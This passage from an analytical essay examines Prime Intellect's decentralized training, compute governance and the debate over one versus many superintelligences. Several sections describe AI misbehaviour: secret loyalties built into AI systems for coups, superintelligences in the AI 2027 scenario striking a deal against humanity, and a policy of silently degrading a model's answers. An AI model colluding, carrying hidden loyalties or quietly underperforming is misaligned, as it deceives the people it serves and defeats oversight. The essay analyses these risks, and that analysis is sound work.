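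Jaghouar and colleagues had also cited Bitcoin in the INTELLECT-1 report, noting that its network grew from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in twelve years. They argued that with the right incentives, pooled AI training could outgrow any single facility. Providing those incentives is difficult because someone who helps train a free model gets the same model as everyone else, whereas Bitcoin miners earn something they can sell.

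Better methods for decentralized training will not necessarily favour small projects. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run that one developer could spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Big companies could use the technique too, although Epoch AI expects them to build larger single sites first.

Open-weight models are much closer to the frontier than distributed training is. In early 2025 Weisser thought that R1 had eliminated the closed companies' lead. He was too optimistic, but the remaining lead is short. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones on sale, and the leading labs have stronger models that they have not released. Distributed training contributed almost nothing to this progress, since the strong open models come mostly from Chinese companies that trained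 them on their own large clusters and then released the weights. Those companies could stop releasing weights, or their government could make them stop.

### Whether regulators can still see the large runs

Weisser holds that distributed training makes compute governance unworkable, because regulators would have no big building to inspect. Clark took the possibility seriously in April 2025. He wrote that much AI policy assumes only a few organizations can assemble enough chips, and that good distributed models could bring in "loose federations of organizations pooling compute". He also predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025. He was right, though the run came from Covenant AI rather than Prime Intellect. It had 72 billion parameters and was under way at the end of that month. His larger claim depended on such models being good enough to earn money, and INTELLECT-2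 hardly improved on the model it started from.

Governance researchers accept part of Weisser's argument. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain that people in policy debates confuse one developer using several clusters with a community pooling its machines. They expect both kinds of training to make large runs harder to detect and shut down, but they think some tools, such as export controls on chips, remain useful. Like Weisser, they also say that decentralized AI might reduce harmful concentrations of power.

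Later papers express more concern about distributed training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the assumption of centralized training "increasingly fragile" and warns that frontier runs could become harder to detect within a decade. It also cites a critic named Mueller, whose view is close to Weisser's. Mueller argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) instead concludes that regulators should write rules with distributed training in mind. It notes that a frontier-scale data centre is too large and uses too much power to hide.

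Distributed training is still too small to pose much of a problem for regulators. The largest distributed runs in Epoch AI's estimates used about a seventeenth of the compute that would meet the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, so the Act's stricter duties do not apply to projects like Weisser's. If that compute grew twentyfold annually, a distributed run would reach the threshold in about a year, but the Act's duties would fall on whoever released the model, wherever the chips were. Prime Intellect would also have been easy for regulators to find, because it is a registered company and put its first run on a public dashboard.

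Weisser's claim would be much stronger if anonymous groups could train dangerous models on scattered machines. Governments would then have to either tolerate some of those runs or monitor far more of the world's computers, and that surveillance would itself concentrate power. The title of Transformer's article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* is about right.

### From decentralized platform to cloud company

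Prime Intellect attracted a wider range of backers as it grew. Blockchain investors led its 2024 seed round. Founders Fund, a large Silicon Valley venture firm, led the next round, which the company announced in *$15M to Build The Open Superintelligence Stack* (2025). Radical Ventures led the July 2026 round, and Axios (2026) lists the investment firm Iconiq and the chip and computer makers among the backers. The earlier investors, including the blockchain investors, took part again.

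Palazzolo calls Prime Intellect a "neocloud", a term for the newer companies that rent out AI chips in competition with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The label fits the company's sources of income. Sacra, an investment research site, reports that it earns money by renting out GPUs, managing customers' training, running models for them, and providing sandboxes (isolated computers in which AI systems can safely run code). NVIDIA, which profits whether its chips go to a few giants or thousands of small firms, is a supplier and shareholder of Prime Intellect and, according to Sacra, also a customer.

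Radical Ventures still describes the business as "decentralized infrastructure" and credits it with up to 96 percent compute utilization across several continents. The INTELLECT-1 report gives 96 percent for sites within the United States and 83 percent across continents.

Prime Intellect argued in July 2026 that training from scratch had concentrated frontier AI in a handful of labs, but that "RL breaks that open: companies can now own their model optimization loop". RL is reinforcement learning, and the loop is the cycle of using a model, scoring the results and training it further. INTELLECT-3 supports this argument. A firm that can improve an open model on its own tasks doesn't have to rent one from OpenAI.

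The founders wrote in 2024 for anyone able to contribute, but the 2026 announcement is aimed at companies and offers them a "compounding moat", a lead over competitors that grows over time. It is better for six thousand customers to have such leads than for five labs to control everything, but most people AI will affect are not among those customers.

The new argument also depends on someone else having already done the expensive first stage of training. Alibaba did it for INTELLECT-2, and Z.ai did it for INTELLECT-3. Prime Intellect also relies on Z.ai for its everyday work. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how some 2,000 AI agents rewrote the company's coding assistant in two weeks, using more than 200 billion tokens from the company's own copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Prime Intellect can keep that copy, but it will need Z.ai or a similar company to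 supply a newer model.

### What became of shared ownership

In their 2024 plan, the founders promised contributors a share in the models' "ownership and benefits" (quoted in NFTgators) and "collective governance of AI models and compute" (announcement carried by TMCnet, 2024).

INTELLECT-2 put part of the idea of shared ownership into practice. A ledger on a test network recorded who owned the training run and what each machine had contributed, and the system rewarded valid work and expelled machines that sent bad results. Any scheme of shared ownership would need such records. But Jaghouar and colleagues describe no way for contributors to vote on what the model should learn or who should profit from it. INTELLECT-3 did not use contributors' machines, and PYMNTS does not list shared ownership among the plans for the 2026 funding.

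Releasing the weights made the original idea harder to carry out. A share in a model has value if its owners can charge for the model, but anyone can download the INTELLECT models for free. The programmable licences in the 2024 plan would have brought in money, but only by making the models less open. Prime Intellect instead gave away the models, its training software and a public library of more than 500 practice environments for reinforcement learning, many of them from outsiders. It charged for machines and services, and that income belongs to the company and its shareholders.

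## One superintelligence or many: Weisser's 2026 claim and the AI safety debate

By the spring of 2026, Prime Intellect had made its models available to everyone but had given almost no one a share in their ownership. Weisser was also putting his case in a new way. In an interview that The Generalist published on 24 March, he told the host, Mario Gabriele, that "the biggest risk is actually locking in a very narrow monoculture for superintelligence". He added, "One superintelligence is much less safe than infinite superintelligence."

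A monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Applied to AI, the word can mean that a few owners hold all the systems, or that all the systems are built alike and so share the same flaws. Weisser mainly fears concentrated ownership. The comparison fits shared flaws better, and open weights do much less to address those than to address concentrated ownership.

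### From where models are trained to who can improve them

Fortune (2024) reported the company's promise that anyone could help train open models. Two years later, Weisser talked mostly about who can improve an existing model. On a mid-2026 panel, transcribed in AI Engineer's *Local Models* (2026), he said he wanted to open "not just the models, but also the full stack" for training them. He advised the programmers in the audience to take the best open model and train it further on their own product.

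His example was Ramp, a finance software company. According to Prime Intellect's *$130M Series A to Build the Open Superintelligence Stack*, Ramp trained a 35-billion-parameter model that beat Anthropic's much larger Opus at finding answers in spreadsheets. Weisser said such work took a week or two. He also thought it "pretty likely" that within twelve months open models would be better than Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model.

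The computer scientist James Landay agrees that releasing weights alone is not enough. He argues in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) that science and society need models that are truly open source, which usually means releasing the training data and code as well.

The new emphasis is more practical than the old one, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Ten thousand companies with spreadsheet models like Ramp's would depend less on OpenAI, but those models would not enable any of them to resist the owner of a superintelligence. Many systems could check one another only if many parties had systems of roughly equal general ability.

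Some critics fear the power to improve models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to publish its work because he assumed that anyone with a model could then be "their own frontier lab". He finds that prospect scarier than the present, in which people can use an open model "but not improve upon it". This understates what outsiders can already do, since both Ramp and Prime Intellect have improved open models. But Alexander has identified the right disagreement, because Weisser is trying to create the world that Alexander was relieved to have avoided.

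### How many systems, and how many must fail

A made-up example shows what Weisser's claim depends on. Suppose each superintelligence independently has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. With a single system, the risk of disaster is 10 percent.

With ten systems, everything turns on how many dangerous ones it takes to cause a disaster. If one is enough, the world is safe only when all ten are safe. The chance of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the risk is about 65 percent. Suppose instead that the safe systems can contain the dangerous ones unless they are outnumbered. Then a disaster needs at least six dangerous systems, and its probability is

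P = Σ C(10, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k systems out of ten. This comes to about 0.015 percent. So the same ten systems are either six and a half times as dangerous as one or nearly 700 times safer. Adding more systems pushes the two answers further apart. With fifty, the risk is 99.5 percent if one dangerous system is enough and practically zero if it takes a majority. Weisser's "infinite superintelligence" is therefore either certain ruin or perfect safety, depending on an assumption that he leaves unstated.

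Neither assumption is right for every danger, and Weisser's claim is much more plausible for tyranny than for terrorism. One system that helps its user release a deadly and contagious virus may be enough to cause a disaster, whatever the other systems do. A would-be dictator has to overcome everyone else, so the majority rule is closer to the truth in that case, provided the systems are about equally strong.

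The example also assumes independence, which real systems lack. There might be a 5 percent chance of a flaw common to all ten, perhaps from a shared training method, with separate flaws bringing each system's overall risk to the same 10 percent. At the extreme, all ten are copies of one model, so either all are safe or all are dangerous.

| Ten systems, each with a 10% risk | One dangerous system is enough | At least six must be dangerous |
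|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 65% | 0.015% |
| 5% chance of a shared flaw | 45% | 5% |
| Copies of one model | 10% | 10% |

If disaster requires a majority of the systems to be dangerous, even a small chance of a shared flaw removes most of the protection of having many systems. A 1 percent chance of a common flaw raises the risk to about 1 percent, some seventy times what it would be if the systems failed independently. But if one dangerous system is enough to cause disaster, copies of a single system are the safest arrangement, because there is one chance of failure instead of ten. A monoculture is therefore more dangerous only when the other systems could have helped prevent the disaster.

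Prime Intellect's own work shows how easy it is to mistake many copies of one model for many separate systems. Thomas and colleagues show 2,209 agents exchanging 16,758 messages in the recorded sessions of the project to rewrite the company's coding assistant. The agents used the same model, GLM-5.3, so for this purpose they count as one system. If most people followed Weisser's advice to start from the best open model, hundreds of products would similarly derive from a few Chinese or American models, and further training might not remove a flaw they inherited.

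If ten people each hold a copy of an obedient model, the copies have the same flaws but serve people with different intentions. Open weights can therefore help against a bad owner, which is what Weisser fears most, but they do little against misalignment.

Different systems might also join forces. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast written as a story by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, the American and Chinese superintelligences make a deal at humanity's expense. If dangerous systems can bargain more easily than safe ones can organize a defence, six may be too high a threshold.

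Today's market is far from having infinitely many AI providers. Three account for roughly 88 percent of American companies' use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author, Hrant Kostanyan, works at Reflection, a developer of open models. The figure overstates the concentration somewhat because it leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. But even three systems are much safer than one if a disaster requires a majority to fail. If each independently has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, the chance that two or more are dangerous is 2.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single system. Competition among a few closed labs might therefore provide much of the safety Weisser wants, if the labs are independent and none pulls far ahead.

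### Researchers who share the fear and want other remedies

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research group Forethought, is the most detailed safety work on concentrated power. It describes three ways AI could help someone seize a country without relying on soldiers and officials who might refuse. A leader could replace officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Insiders at a lab could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, and later copies could carry it into the army and the civil service. Or a small group could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking.

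Forethought and Weisser agree that none of this requires an AI that disobeys the person it secretly or openly serves, and that sole access is dangerous, but Forethought proposes different remedies. It wants developers to train models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, outside auditors to look for hidden loyalties, and labs to monitor how their own staff use the strongest systems. It also wants labs to share those systems with several branches of government and other institutions so that each can check the rest, which would provide broad access without open weights.

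The two approaches conflict. A trained refusal is useful only while the user cannot retrain the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can. But a lab's chief executive can also have the refusal trained out, which is why Forethought's plan relies heavily on auditors. If no law gives auditors access to the lab, outsiders have only the lab's word, and Weisser's distrust is reasonable.

Kokotajlo wants the labs to be more transparent. He told Rodriguez that artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2029, which would leave little time to build a rival to the labs. In a 2024 *Time* article, he and the policy writer Dean Ball asked labs to disclose what their unreleased systems can do and which goals they train into them, and called for legal protection for whistleblowers. These measures would let the public see how roughly ten minds are coming to decide so much, but the public would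 still need some power to object.

The heads of the labs have expressed this fear too. Wheatley (2026) reported on the news site SiliconANGLE that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had done so. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) wrote that he worries most about authoritarian governments building stronger AI than America's and using it to gain permanent military superiority or repress their own people. He considers whether such a government publishes its weights irrelevant. He is surely right about that case, since a government gains nothing by sharing the AI it uses for repression. However, Weisser also worries about other owners of AI, including Amodei's company, Anthropic.

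### The case for keeping control narrow

Nick Bostrom, whose forecasts Weisser accepts, also wrote the best-known argument against spreading dangerous technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if people could have made nuclear bombs from sand and a microwave oven. No government could have stopped people from making them at home, and a few people in any large population would have used one.

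Bostrom hypothesizes that continued progress will eventually produce such a technology, and that it will very likely devastate civilization unless the world first becomes much better at preventing individual crimes and at acting together. This scenario belongs in the column of the table where one dangerous system is enough to cause catastrophe. Having many superintelligences would make matters worse because they would invent technologies faster and more people would be able to use those technologies.

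His possible remedies include surveillance of everyone and effective global government, and he acknowledges that they could make tyranny worse. They amount to nearly everything Weisser objects to. But the hypothesis gives a reason to build such powers only if black balls exist and milder precautions cannot stop them, and nobody has established either.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer, made a similar argument about superintelligence in *ASI Existential Risk* (2025), saying that the danger lies in the knowledge itself. A superintelligence might discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple ways to cause mass death, and if it is perfectly obedient it will give them to whoever asks. His *Which Future?* (2026) begins with Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought nearly inert joined in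 the reaction. If the best specialists could misjudge their own device so badly, testing offers little protection, both for a developer about to release a model nobody can recall and for a closed lab that relies on private tests.

Malo Bourgon asked Canadian legislators a narrower question, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said developers should be able to make models that help discover drugs, but that some of those models might also help someone create "an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon", and he asked whether those should be open-source. A government could prohibit their open-source release and still allow a hundred companies to build them, which could preserve much of the plurality that Weisser wants.

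Seth Herd made a broader case for limiting control of AI to a few people on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he assumes that alignment works and every AI does what its owner wants. The more owners there are, the more likely it is that one will be vicious or frightened enough to attack first, and he suspects that attacking will be easier than defending. He therefore proposes that a small group use its early lead to stop others from building their own AIs. The reasoning is sound if he is right about attack and defence, but the group would have to stay trustworthy for as long as it ruled, because nobody else could remove it.

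Platformer, a technology newsletter, drew a comparison with the dragons in *Game of Thrones*. When one power had dragons, it brutally enforced peace, and when two had them, there was civil war. Fiction is poor evidence, but the comparison is a useful reminder that moving from one holder to two may be the most dangerous step, even if a thousand would be safe. Weisser's objection to concentrated power still stands, since the peace under one holder was brutal.

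The futurist Ramez Naam replies to arguments of this kind that the fear of runaway AI comes largely from thought experiments, while the fear of concentrated power "rests on more than a century of history". That history is a good reason to take tyranny seriously, but it does not settle how widely to spread a weapon. The same history includes the nuclear bomb, which nine states now have, and few people think the world would be safer if ninety states had it.

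### Losing influence when nobody seizes it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that neither side's account covers. Governments listen to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers, and companies need employees and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose their practical reasons for serving people, even without a coup or a machine rebellion. Each step makes sense to the person who takes it, because a firm that keeps its human managers loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps its human officers fears a faster enemy.

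This argument is awkward for Weisser because competition drives the whole process, and a thousand superintelligences with a thousand owners would create more competition than one would. His best answer is that people should own part of the systems that replace their labour, so that they keep an income and perhaps some influence. But Prime Intellect has done less to carry out shared ownership than any other part of the 2024 plan.

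### Restricted access and open weights in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general sale because it was so good at hacking, and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. This gave defenders access first, as advocates of d/acc recommend. Anthropic could do this only because the weights were closed, which also meant that one company chose which defenders to help.

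The next case favours Weisser. Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale in June, and the US government pulled it the same month (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*). Lucas Atkins, the chief technology officer of the open-model company Arcee AI, said on the panel that AI Engineer transcribed that a "tremendous number" of businesses then turned to new Chinese open models because they could trust that they would always have access. Atkins gave no figures, and his company sells an alternative to closed models. Still, a government decision took a product away from a leading lab's customers overnight, which could not have happened with a model they had downloaded. Anthropic was selling a newer Fable by November.

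In July, after reports that American officials might bar companies from using Chinese open models, more than a hundred companies signed a letter defending open weights. In the text Microsoft published, they argued that open weights create competition in chips and cloud services as well as models, and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. The signers included Microsoft, NVIDIA, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, according to Astral Codex Ten. These are among the industry's most powerful companies, and their support suggests that they do not expect open weights to reduce that power much. Many open models run on their chips and in their data centres. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei denied ever seeking a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

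Alexander takes no side on open weights, for reasons of timing. He thinks the closed labs are about six months ahead, which would give them time to warn of a danger before an open model posed it. He also expects harm from misuse to grow gradually, with AI making a bioterrorist twice as effective before it makes one a thousand times as effective, and he expects governments to ban open weights after the first small disaster. The best objection, which he raises himself, is that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that nobody may attempt one while AI's help is still modest.

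He worries less about hacking than about biology. He expects criminals to use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, but he thinks governments would act long before the internet collapsed, and he allows that defenders with their own AI might hold the criminals off. In effect, he assumes that one bad user is not enough to cause a disaster by hacking. If he is right, that mildly supports Weisser's case, but it would be rash to extend the conclusion from today's hacking tools to superintelligence, or from software to biology, where defenders cannot send out a patch overnight.

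### A research commons

Konwinski looks for a position between closed labs and openness "at all costs". He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but he objects to who makes the decisions. He cites an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped it after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company's real mistake was assuming that the decision was its to make.

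He proposes a research commons, an institution where scientists from universities, industry and public bodies would share frontier-scale computing power and the strongest models. Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it. He compares AI to medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could openly find and correct mistakes. A commons could let thousands of researchers examine a dangerous model without publishing its weights, which would meet much of Weisser's demand for inspection and ease much of Bourgon's worry about release.

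A commons might also reduce shared flaws. Konwinski concedes that it could not match the budgets of the largest labs, but he hopes that scarcity would push its researchers toward designs and alignment methods that the labs overlook. Systems built very differently would be more likely to fail separately than copies of GLM-5.3 would.

The commons would itself be a powerful institution. Konwinski says a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train. Whoever supplies that money will expect a say in who may use the machines and which results to publish. Konwinski does not set out rules for either decision.
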